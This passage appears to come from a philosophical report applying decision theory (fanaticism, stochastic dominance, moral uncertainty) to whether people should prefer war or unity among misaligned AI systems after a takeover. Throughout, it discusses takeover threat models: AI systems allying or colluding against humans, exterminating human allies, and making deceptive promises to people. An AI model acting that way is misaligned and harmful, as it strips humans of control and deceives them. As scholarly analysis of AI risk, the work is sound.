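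A second rule applies to whole plans and deals with the fanatic's trap. A person must not plan to swap every possible result of Blue Plus for Green, but they need not decide in advance which result to leave out of the plan. They can therefore keep maximising expected value in each finite choice without ever naming a ceiling. Anti-fanatics have less freedom, because a finite set of options is enough to make their preferences circular, and they must then give up at least one of their refusals.

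### Does permissivism say enough?

Tarsney acknowledges the worry that permissivism permits too much. A person who asks whether to hope for conflict among AI systems learns only that either answer could be rational.

But a preference in one case still commits a person in others. Whatever the shape of their utility function, an expected utility maximiser who prefers conflict in the worked example must also be willing to give up *secure* subordinate survival for a one-in-400,000 chance of recovery, with extinction otherwise. One who prefers unity must refuse that gamble at longer odds. Many people will find the choice between secure survival and the gamble easier to think about than the original one, because one of the options is certain. If they would always refuse the gamble at one in 400,000, they can't consistently prefer conflict unless they reject expected utility theory.

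In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value over a long series of moral decisions, and that this preference should guide each decision in the series. Like the earlier appeal to averaging over many gambles, the argument fits an AI takeover badly, because the takeover's stakes would far outweigh everything else in the series.

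Tarsney thinks permissivism leaves people much less freedom in practice than in theory, because they are so uncertain about the rest of the universe.

### How distant uncertainty restricts choice

The argument comes from an earlier paper, Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), which proved that an option with higher expected value can stochastically dominate its rival once we include uncertainty about everything the choice does not affect. Wilkinson's Indology objection relied on the same effect. Almost every theory of rational choice forbids choosing a stochastically dominated option, so when the option with higher expected value dominates, cautious people and permissivists have to agree with those who maximise expected value.

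Tarsney's simplest example is a gamble that saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. Considered alone, the gamble does not stochastically dominate doing nothing, because tails makes things worse. But it can do so for someone who cares about the total number of good lives in the universe and doesn't know what that total is. For example, heads brings the total to at least 1,000 if it would otherwise have been 998 or 999, while tails brings it below 1,000 if it would otherwise have been exactly 1,000. The gamble therefore makes a total of at least 1,000 more likely, unless 1,000 was at least as probable as 998 and 999 combined. If the gamble also makes the universe more likely to reach every other total, it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

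Even modest uncertainty can produce this effect. Tarsney imagines someone who is 95 per cent confident that the value of everything else lies within a range of 1,000 lives. They can take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. The gamble has higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two lives is above 0.25. It stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 0.2523, which leaves almost no room for differences in attitude to risk.

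Rationality leaves more room for either choice when the prize is large and unlikely. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it has higher expected value at any chance above 0.00025, but it dominates only above about 0.003, twelve times as high. For any amount of uncertainty, there is a probability below which no prize, however large, makes the gamble dominant. *Exceeding Expectations* applies this to Pascal's mugger. Once the victim's confidence in the promise falls below that level, the mugger can't create a duty to pay by promising more, although paying may still be permissible.

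### Could AI conflict dominate AI unity?

The same method works for the two AI futures. Take any level of total value the universe might reach. If the value of everything outside humanity's future falls short of that level by less than one unit, human survival in any form makes up the difference, and survival is 40 percentage points more likely under unity. If it falls short by one unit to a trillion, only human recovery makes up the difference, and the chance of recovery is one in a million higher under conflict. Conflict therefore dominates only if, for every level, a shortfall of one unit to a trillion is at least 400,000 times as probable as a shortfall of less than one unit.

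The wider range is about a trillion times as wide as the narrower one, so a person whose uncertainty is spread out enough will meet this condition. If their probabilities fall exponentially on both sides of a central estimate, conflict dominates when the middle half of their distribution spans about 555,000 units or more. At ten billion lives per unit, as before, that is about 5.55 quadrillion lives.

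Tarsney thinks anyone who counts all the value in the universe can safely assume that their uncertainty about it has a spread of at least a billion lives. That is enough to require a donor to fund a long shot with an astronomical prize instead of saving one life for certain, as long as the chance of success is well above one in a billion. But people who choose conflict give up a large chance of survival for ten billion people, and a spread of a billion lives is only a tenth of that. With so little uncertainty, conflict would have to raise the chance of recovery by about 40 percentage points to dominate.

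Tarsney's minimum is deliberately low. Animals in the past vastly outnumbered people, and nobody knows how good or bad their lives were. The alien civilisation imagined earlier alone would be worth ten million units. Someone who has no idea how many such civilisations exist may well be uncertain enough.

Besides being widely spread, the probability must not be concentrated in any narrow range. Tarsney's second theorem implies that conflict cannot dominate if any band one unit wide contains more than 2.5 millionths of the probability. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is alone, and that in this case they would know the value of everything else to within one unit. That band contains 40,000 times the limit, and no amount of uncertainty about aliens can change that. Conflict could dominate only if the person were unsure by tens of thousands of units about the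 value of past life on Earth, which depends on how much they think animals' lives count.

Whether conflict dominates also depends on the distribution's tails. They must fall no faster than exponentially, and the lower one must be endless, meaning there is no limit to how bad the rest of the universe could be. Under an ordinary bell curve, probability falls so fast far below the centre that a narrow range of very bad outcomes is eventually more probable than all worse outcomes together. Conflict then fails to dominate, however wide the curve.

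Tarsney has good arguments that our uncertainty is like this. There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and the average life in it might be good or bad. If a person gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, their overall distribution inherits those tails. These arguments are persuasive about the extremes, but they don't rule out a lump in the middle of the distribution.

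The theorems also assume that value elsewhere is independent of what happens to humanity, which is doubtful here. If civilisations seldom survive the creation of powerful AI, there are probably fewer flourishing ones elsewhere, and human recovery is less likely too. Recovery would then tend to happen in universes that were already good, and would do little to improve the worst ones. This is a problem because conflict dominates only if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of total value, including the lowest.

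A one-in-a-million chance of recovery might be enough for conflict to dominate unity, but only for someone whose uncertainty is enormous, smooth and unrelated to humanity's prospects. The argument also doesn't apply to people who care about humanity's future for its own sake and not as part of a universal total. They don't count value elsewhere in the universe, so permissivism still allows them to prefer either conflict or unity.

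Even for people who count everything, Tarsney thinks the argument eventually stops applying. There is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that will end humanity if you pass it on. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance does not require this, because these precautions reduce the risk too little to justify the sacrifice.

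### Not knowing which decision theory is right

A thoughtful reader might remain unsure of all these arguments. They might be 99.9 per cent confident that they should use bounded utility with K at 1,000, and 0.1 per cent confident that they should maximise expected value. What should they prefer?

A prominent proposal for handling moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The person multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, then adds up the results. The rule treats uncertainty about moral theories the same way as uncertainty about facts such as the weather.

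To apply it we need a common scale, so suppose that both theories give the same weight to a very small amount of value. Unity is then better by about 0.4 units on the bounded theory, while conflict is better by about a million units on the theory that maximises expected value. Conflict is therefore better overall if the person's credence in maximising expected value is above about one in 2.5 million, and their credence is 2,500 times that. Raising the value of recovery would lower the required credence further, because the bounded theory's score for conflict would barely change.

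Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example of someone with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The moderate theory favours the first option by 10 to 5, and the fanatical theory favours the second by 1,000,000 to 5. The options' expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the theory the person almost entirely rejects determines which option scores higher.

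The blogger Bentham's Bulldog welcomes this result. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025) compares three gifts. The first is 50,000 units of value if value has an upper limit. The second is 10 billion units if it has none. The third is a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value, again only if value has no limit. For someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the second gift seems better than the first. The third is better than the second if we should maximise expected value when value is unlimited. So the third is better than the first, and the fanatical possibility determines which gift to prefer.

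A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that we can't count value like apples, and that different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument needs no general scale, only a pair of cases in which something on one theory is clearly better than something on another. That is a much smaller assumption, but the whole argument still depends on it. Someone who thinks that reasons on one theory are neither stronger nor weaker than reasons on another will not accept any such pair.

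Baker considers several ways of stopping the takeover from within and finds a problem with each. One is to put a ceiling on choiceworthiness itself. This gives the moderate answer in the example, but a person who is unsure whether to be cautious about value will presumably also be unsure whether to be cautious about choiceworthiness. The same dispute then arises one level up, and the stakes again look far higher on the view without a ceiling.

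Another option is to leave out theories that we know to be false. We may know that a mugger has no magical powers, but few people can claim to know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For any theory, there is another that gives the same verdict in every case but implies that everything matters a million times more. Since the two also give the same reasons for their verdicts, it is hard to see what evidence could count against only the second.

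We could also rescale the theories so that they all have the same spread of scores. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so the size of the stakes no longer matters.

### Rules that resist a takeover

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, compare four rules for combining theories by whether theories with little credence can always determine how options are ranked. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that settle the ranking by themselves, even though the original theories rank the options differently.

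The last column of the table applies each rule to the person who is 99.9 per cent confident in bounded utility.

| Rule | What it compares | Credence that can take control | Preferred AI future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | average score, weighted by credence | any, however small | conflict |
| Maximin | lowest score on any theory | any, however small | unity |
| Trimmed mean, cutting up to 10% from each end | weighted average without the extreme scores | anything above 10% | unity |
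| Highest median | middle score, weighted by credence | none below 50% | unity |

Maximin favours unity here only because subordinate survival is not a disaster on either theory. If the person assigned even a one-in-a-billion probability to a theory on which living under AI rule is hideous, maximin would favour conflict, since conflict makes that outcome less likely.

The trimmed mean resembles tail discounting, but applies to theories instead of outcomes, and it has a similarly abrupt threshold. If the person's credence in maximising expected value is 10 per cent, the rule excludes that theory's enormous score for conflict. At 11 per cent, the rule counts the score in full, and conflict wins by more than 100,000 units.

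The median has no such sudden cutoff below 50 per cent, but it can give a theory held with 49 per cent credence no influence on a choice between two theories, even if everything is at stake according to one and almost nothing according to the other. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may seem a serious drawback and suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise. That seems sensible for a committee, or for a machine that has to act on behalf of people with different moral views, which is the use they have in mind. It is less satisfying for one person trying to work out what is true, who would have to explain why 10 per cent is the right amount to trim.

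Such a person may be unsure which of the four rules to use, and a rule for choosing among them would raise the same question again. Baker mentions that one could stop this regress by denying that there are any higher rules. On this view, people ought to follow the correct decision theory, whatever their doubts about it. This protects a cautious person from a takeover if caution is correct, but it doesn't help them find out whether it is.

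Permissivists face a problem too. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that either answer is rational and 1 per cent sure that only maximising expected value is. If "either answer" means that unity and conflict are equally choiceworthy, the 1 per cent breaks the tie in favour of conflict. Szabo and colleagues would not call that fanaticism, since they think it reasonable for a theory with little credence to act as a tiebreaker. But if the person has no preference between the two and doesn't consider them equal either, there is no tie to break. Someone torn between medicine and music can stay torn if one of them offers £50 more, though perhaps not if it offers £5 million more. Whether 1 per cent of a million units is more like the £50 or the £5 million depends on the common scale that O'Connor rejects.

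## How likely human recovery after an AI war is

The one-in-a-million chance of human recovery used so far is an assumption, and the disputes about decision theory matter only for some values of that chance. Suppose the chance of recovery under AI conflict were 1 in 100 and the extra risk of extinction stayed at 40 percentage points. Someone who maximises expected value would prefer conflict, as would the person with bounded utility and K at 1,000. The person with logarithmic utility would find the two options almost equal. Of the proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities, only Nicolaus Bernoulli's would exclude a 1 in 100 chance. Preferring conflict might still be a mistake, but it would be no more fanatical than agreeing to dangerous surgery.

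If the chance of recovery were 1 in 10²⁰, conflict would be the worse choice even by expected value. Recovery would have to be worth about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as much as subordinate survival to make up for the added risk, and in the worked example it is worth only a trillion times as much. Someone who still preferred conflict would have to keep raising the value of recovery as the chance fell, much as the mugger in Pascal's mugging raises the promised reward to offset Pascal's doubt.

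The estimate of extinction risk matters much less than the estimate of the chance of recovery. If war added 10 percentage points of extinction risk instead of 40, the break-even chance of recovery would fall only by a factor of four, but an estimate of the actual chance could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion.

### Four ways a war could help people

The AI systems might ruin one another, since they depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, and a long war could destroy all of these. For people to benefit, the war would have to disable every system capable of ruling, including its backups, while sparing enough people and enough of what they need to live. People would then have to take charge before any damaged system rebuilt itself.

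Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their model on cybersecurity, and it leaves no room for human recovery. A successful attack disables its target permanently, and a completed defence stops all later attacks, so a war ends with either one ruler or several secure ones. A physical war could ruin both sides, but it could also kill the people who live among the targets. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that enemies limit their violence by finding similarities that each expects the other to respect, such as having cities and civilians. He doubts that people and AI systems would have enough in common for this. Two AI systems might have enough in common to agree to spare each other's data centres, but neither would have human civilians of its own to protect through a similar agreement.

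In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies to an essay on deaths from AI takeover. He expects people to fight back, and therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If the same is true of a war among AI systems, humanity is unlikely to survive badly weakened but with the machines even worse off, as this route to recovery requires.

A second possibility is that one side needs human allies. People might run its power stations, repair its equipment or sabotage its rivals. They would need to offer something that it could not get more easily by force, and to end the war with some power that the winner could not take back. The second condition is harder to meet. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems declare themselves the new government and somewhat less than half of humanity accepts them.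 With the systems' help, these people win a global war against everyone else. They live pleasantly under AI control until the economy no longer needs them, and then the systems exterminate them.

Nobody can enforce a bargain between people and their AI allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, point out that a weaker AI system has no reason to make concessions to a stronger one that would still gain by attacking afterwards. People would be in the same position, because an ally that promised to return control after the war would have to keep its promise when it needed them least. Goldstein also notes that models of strategic bargaining stop applying when one party is dramatically stronger, as when people step on anthills.

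The worked example assumes that all the systems are misaligned, but some might be partly aligned, pursuing their own goals while giving some weight to what people want. For humans to recover this way, a coalition of such systems would have to win, still care about people afterward, and care enough to hand control back. If it ruled kindly instead, the result would be subordinate survival.

Fighting could gradually weaken that concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems as an evolving population and reaches a similar result. People can establish alignment by controlling which systems spread, but it gradually declines unless what people give in return continues to favour aligned systems.

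Finally, a war might set AI back without destroying it, leaving the surviving systems dependent on people again. In the same evolutionary model, a shrinking human population makes it harder for AI systems to reproduce and leaves them more vulnerable to shocks. So a war that killed many people might also weaken the AI systems that started it, but only if AI still needed human help to grow. Even then, the setback would only give people time to learn how to build safe systems or agree not to build dangerous ones. If they did neither, they would lose control again.

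Recoveries may also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that run down their resources, collapse and recover. A civilisation that regains no more than 15 per cent of what it had goes through three rapid cycles of collapse and recovery in a thousand years. One that regains 60 per cent goes through only one cycle, and its first collapse comes much later. The results depend heavily on how much a civilisation regains, and nobody knows how much that would be after an AI war.

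All four routes face a further difficulty. People would have the best chance against relatively weak AI systems, but Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the essay Levin answers, suggests that weaker systems would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to secure power without doing so.

### Would the rivals unite against people?

The most hopeful argument about rival AI systems comes from a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in which each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single ruling system. This helps people if one aligned system can protect them through politics.

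Having many systems is much less of an advantage in a war. If the ten systems are equally powerful and at least half must be friendly for the friendly side to win, its chance is only about 1 in 600, and adding more systems lowers it further. Influence through a coalition also depends on the systems having reasons not to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker and keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead, which would encourage defence. They also concede that if persistent conflict were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single ruler being aligned.

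*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* is much less hopeful. Besides the story about colonial powers, it gives two more technical reasons to expect an alliance. One is that superintelligent systems would come to reason in similar ways, because some ways of reasoning are better than others and each system would look for the best. Each could then predict what the others would decide, so they could agree on a deal without communicating. People could not take part because they could not follow this reasoning, and the systems could not use it to predict what people would decide.

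The other reason is that the systems might learn to write down their goals precisely. They could then build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals and give it all their resources. Each would get a share of the future without having to trust the others. People could not safely join such an agreement because they would not know how to specify their own values or check that the successor had them. Any of the systems could teach people how to do this, but it would then have to divide the future among more parties.

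Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children are supposed to govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths realise they can take the children's treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare using AI systems to solve the alignment problem to asking the sociopaths to perform a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths have more reason to set aside their quarrels as the ritual nears completion.

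The strongest objection to preferring conflict is that a human recovery would threaten all the AI systems, even if they were fighting each other fiercely. As people got closer to regaining control, each system would have more reason to make peace with its rivals, so a war that gave people a chance to recover could end before they succeeded.

One reader of the post about an alliance objects that it ignores partly aligned systems. The reader thinks these would naturally form a coalition around their shared concern for people, as the Allies in the Second World War shared some commitment to democracy, while thoroughly misaligned systems would be allied only by necessity. The reader also disputes the colonial history. Colonial powers often fought one another, and in North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, perhaps partly because of the allies they chose.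 In reply, the reader is asked how often colonised peoples gained by playing one power against another. The reader claims only that outcomes varied greatly, not that colonised peoples generally gained.

Another commenter argues that AI systems would find it hard to collude if they ran as brief, separate tasks and kept no memory of earlier ones. Running them this way may be a useful precaution while companies still control them, but it would do little to prevent collusion after a takeover, since the systems could then give themselves memories.

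A better reply to the alliance argument is that systems in a serious war have already failed to reach a deal that would have spared them its costs. Perhaps they misjudged each other's strength or could not trust each other's promises. Either way, the war is evidence that they are worse at cooperating than the alliance argument assumes, and the same weakness might prevent them from uniting when people start to recover. So the chance of recovery *given* a war is higher than it would seem from considering only how well superintelligent systems could negotiate. It may still be very low, since two systems that fail to agree on how to divide the universe can still agree that people shouldn't have it.

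### What the existing estimates measure

There seems to be no published estimate of the chance that people would regain control after a war among AI systems, and the nearest figures measure other things.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent and about half of the people alive will die. About 15 percentage points of the extinction risk come from industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable, about 5 from the takeover itself, and 4 from AI systems that actively want to kill people or transform them beyond recognition. The total isn't higher because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people could be enough for them to do so.

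That reasoning assumes an AI system that isn't under time pressure. If several systems are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, one that slows down to protect people could lose a substantial part of its share. With many rival systems, at least one is also more likely to benefit from causing mass death, for instance by releasing a pandemic. Both points support the worked example's assumption that conflict is deadlier than unity, but they don't establish how much deadlier. The 25 per cent figure is also uncertain. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the systems would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, while a commenter who shares many of his intuitions can't go above 10 to 15 per cent.

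Surveys cover more people but less specific events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. The survey does not cover who would be in control afterwards. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* reports that views on the chance of an AI takeover range from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent.

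Research on the collapse of civilisation gives some grounds for optimism about survival. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, points out that people lived for thousands of years without modern technology, in almost every climate. Leftover supplies and infrastructure would also keep survivors alive for a while as they learned basic skills. But 80,000 Hours cautions in *Civilisation resilience* that there is very little research on the subject and its hopeful conclusions could be mistaken. Survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic also wouldn't normally face intelligent opponents trying to stop them from rebuilding, as survivors of an AI war might.

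After an AI war, people could rebuild their cities without regaining control, and live under whichever system won. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people can no longer realistically influence the long-term future. Avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how each outcome might come about, but decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

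Without an estimate, we can only work out what different assumptions imply. For people to recover because AI systems ruin one another, the war must disable every system capable of ruling, enough people must survive, they must take charge before any system returns, and they must then avoid losing control again. In the table, each of these four steps has the same chance of success, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

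| Chance of each step | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | about 1 in 80 |
| 1 in 30 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Any of the first three rows is defensible, but the last is hard to defend because it requires being 99.999 per cent sure that each step would fail even if all the earlier ones had succeeded. A reasonable range for this route is therefore about 1 in 100 to one in a trillion. The worked example's one in a million is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The other routes can only add to the total probability of recovery.

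The steps also affect one another. A war destructive enough to disable every AI system would probably kill most people too, making the second step less likely. But survivors might be very reluctant to build such systems again, which would make the fourth step more likely.

Even a successful recovery might be worth far less than a trillion units. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building superintelligent AI to drinking poison. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they concede that a genius doctor might find a miracle cure, but one that leaves the patient paralysed. Likewise, people might regain control of a ruined planet and never leave it. If the chance of regaining control were 1 in 1,000, and only 1 in 1,000 recoveries led to a future worth a trillion units, the chance to use in the worked example would be 1 in a million.

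### When the model may be wrong

Suppose a research group builds a detailed model of AI war, and it gives people a 10⁻¹² chance of recovery. This is not the probability that someone who reads the results should adopt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

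P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The second part is easy to forget and often much larger than the first. In their example, a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

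With the same two allowances for error, the chance of recovery after an AI war is also about one in a million. This estimate would be the same if the model's output were 10⁻²⁰. Expected value would favour conflict if the true chance were 10⁻¹² and unity if it were 10⁻²⁰, but nobody could tell which was right from a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic for most research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The share of flawed papers would be higher, since many flaws don't require retraction. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate,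 it applies a good theory through a bad model, or someone makes a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could cause a disaster. The physics behind that figure is among the best-tested in science, yet the chance of a mistake somewhere in the safety assessment is still far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. A theory of war among superintelligent systems would have no comparable record of success. If there were a 1 in 10 chance that such a theory was wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery if it was, the overall chance of recovery would be about 1 in 10,000, however small the theory's own estimate.

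A second argument can help if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of recovery is still 1 in 1,000 when every argument fails, it would take four such arguments to bring the allowance for error below the break-even chance of 4 × 10⁻¹³. It is hard to think of four arguments about AI war that do not all depend on the same guesses about how capable the systems would be.

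Averaging over one's uncertainty about the chance of recovery seems to suggest that the charge of fanaticism is mistaken, because nobody can be sure that the chance is tiny. Suppose someone gives equal credence to six possible values, from 1 in 100 down to one in a trillion, each a hundredth of the one before. Their overall probability of recovery is about 1 in 600, and almost all of it comes from the highest value. That is enough to make conflict the better option even with bounded utility and K at 1,000.

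But a person can reach 1 in 600 this way without knowing anything about AI wars. The result depends on giving the most optimistic value a sixth of the credence. With a hundredth instead, it would be about 1 in 10,000, which is no longer enough. The formula has the same weakness, because the chance of recovery if the model is wrong is a guess here. Ord and colleagues admit that this figure is usually the harder one to estimate. Their method is a good reason to reject a confident estimate of 10⁻²⁰, but it doesn't support any particular larger number.

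They also consider the objection that an error could just as well make the true probability lower. They answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This is right about the chance of recovery under conflict, but the choice depends on the difference between that chance and the chance under unity, and that difference can be negative.

### A promise from a warring AI system

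Very small probabilities are hard to defend because the models behind them may be wrong, but the size of a prize can also be a reason to think it less likely. Suppose two AI systems are at war and one asks the staff of a power station to cut off its rival's electricity. In return, it promises people the solar system when it wins. When the staff hesitate, it offers the galaxy, and then a billion galaxies.

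Suppose the first promise is worth a million units and the staff think the system has a one in a thousand chance of keeping it. The expected value is 1,000 units. If the system raises its offer to a trillion units, the expected value rises to a billion unless the staff lower the probability. They have good reason to lower it. A lying system can promise a trillion as easily as a million, whereas an honest one would have to give up far more to keep the larger promise and would be more tempted to break it. If the probability falls in proportion to the size of the promise, the expected value stays at 1,000 units. If it falls with the square of the size, the expected value drops to a thousandth of a unit.

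Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. Their Pascal refuses to give one probability for every promise. Instead he says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is

1 / [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)].

However many days the mugger promises, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss. For a promise of x days, she will provide 2ˣ muggers who all silently make the same promise, which raises the expected gain without limit. Pascal can defeat this too by choosing a probability function that falls even faster. The mugger complains, with some justification, that Pascal is inventing probabilities to justify the answer he wants.

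The staff of the power station have better reasons than Pascal to doubt larger promises, because theirs come from the incentives of a system at war and apply whether or not the calculation would otherwise favor accepting. But these reasons don't show exactly how fast the probability should fall as the promise grows. If it falls more slowly than the promise grows, the calculation will still favor accepting a large enough promise.

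Hiller and Hasan prefer another solution, based on the old "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. People can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if refusing it leaves them with equal chances of many other rewards that nobody has mentioned. In Pascal's case the competing offers are hypothetical, but the power station staff can wait for a real one from the rival system. If it offers them the same reward for keeping the electricity on, and they trust both systems equally, the two promises cancel out. The promises don't cancel out if the staff have evidence that one system is more likely to keep its word. That evidence, rather than the size of the reward, should then decide what they do.

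None of this discredits the trillion units in the worked example, since no one is promising them to anybody. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* gives the example of a charity project, which people can care about much more if it would save 20,000 birds rather than 2,000, provided the number comes from a calculation they can check, but shouldn't if someone designing a leaflet picked it. The trillion comes from assumptions about how many people could live beyond Earth and for how long, which anyone can check and dispute.

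The remaining question is whether recovery itself is a reasonable bet. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the expected values are the same, most people would refuse the stranger and accept the warlord's offer.

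Kaczmarek proposes that a rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that occur only in models of the world that the person scarcely believes. Magic between dimensions is outlandish because it could happen only if the world were very different, whereas snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits how most people believe the world works. This rule differs from ignoring every outcome below a certain probability, since the snow and the magic can be equally improbable. It also stops the mugger from winning by raising the offer, because a large enough promise will exceed anything that the person's understanding of the world allows.

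Kaczmarek acknowledges a flaw in the rule. It permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require them to, so someone offered two equally unlikely magical rewards could ignore the larger and choose the smaller. Requiring people to ignore both would avoid this.

The system that offers a billion galaxies soon starts to resemble the mugger under Kaczmarek's test. Whether human recovery also resembles the mugger's offer depends on what a person believes about AI. Someone who takes seriously the idea that AI systems will need vulnerable factories, and could lose them in a war, should treat recovery like snow in Los Angeles, as an unlikely event that is consistent with their beliefs. Someone convinced that any surviving fragment of a superintelligent system would rebuild itself within days can imagine people regaining control only if almost everything they believe about such systems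 is wrong. Even if both put the chance at one in a million, only the second person would be justified in ignoring it.

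## Small chances that count against conflict

In the worked example, human recovery has no chance under AI unity, when in fact it has some small chances. Rounding these down to zero is harmless for someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances, but a fanatic can't do so because the case for AI conflict depends on taking such chances seriously.

A ruling AI system might care about people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes four possible futures for very powerful AI, based on whether people control it and whether it is aligned. In one of them, people have lost control but the AI behaves in ways that improve their welfare. The paper describes this future as far from ideal but preferable to losing control to a hostile system. In this report, such an AI counts as misaligned if it seized power against everyone's wishes. It might hand control back after a century or a million years,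 or it might build a flourishing civilisation in which people live well without ever being in charge. A totalist would count all the good lives in that civilisation, including any that weren't human.

The worked example hides these possibilities by valuing every kind of subordinate survival at one unit. Suppose that survival under AI rule has a chance q of leading to a future as good as recovery, either because the ruler restores human control or because it rules so well. Suppose also that q is the same with or without a war. Unity gives people a 50 per cent chance of survival, so it gains 0.5 × q × 10¹² units. Conflict gains only about 0.1 × q × 10¹². Unity therefore has the higher expected value when

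0.4 × q > 10⁻⁶,

which means when q is above 1 in 400,000. To prefer conflict, someone who maximises expected value has to be at least 99.99975 per cent sure that survival under AI rule would never turn out this well.

Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which should make the systems more likely to have some concern for people than if their goals were chosen at random. This weakens an argument pessimists have for being sure that AI would push people aside. They argue that most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable system pursuing almost any of them would do so. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes this argument to 12 speakers.

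According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), researchers tend to think that an AI takeover would be an ethical catastrophe. They may well be right about the likely result, but a fanatic must also count the unlikely ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If we can't settle that question from the evidence, we can hardly be near-certain about what a victorious system would do over the next billion years.

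### Which chance is larger?

Suppose recovery is unlikely under both options but twice as likely under unity:

| Outcome | Value | Chance under AI unity | Chance under AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
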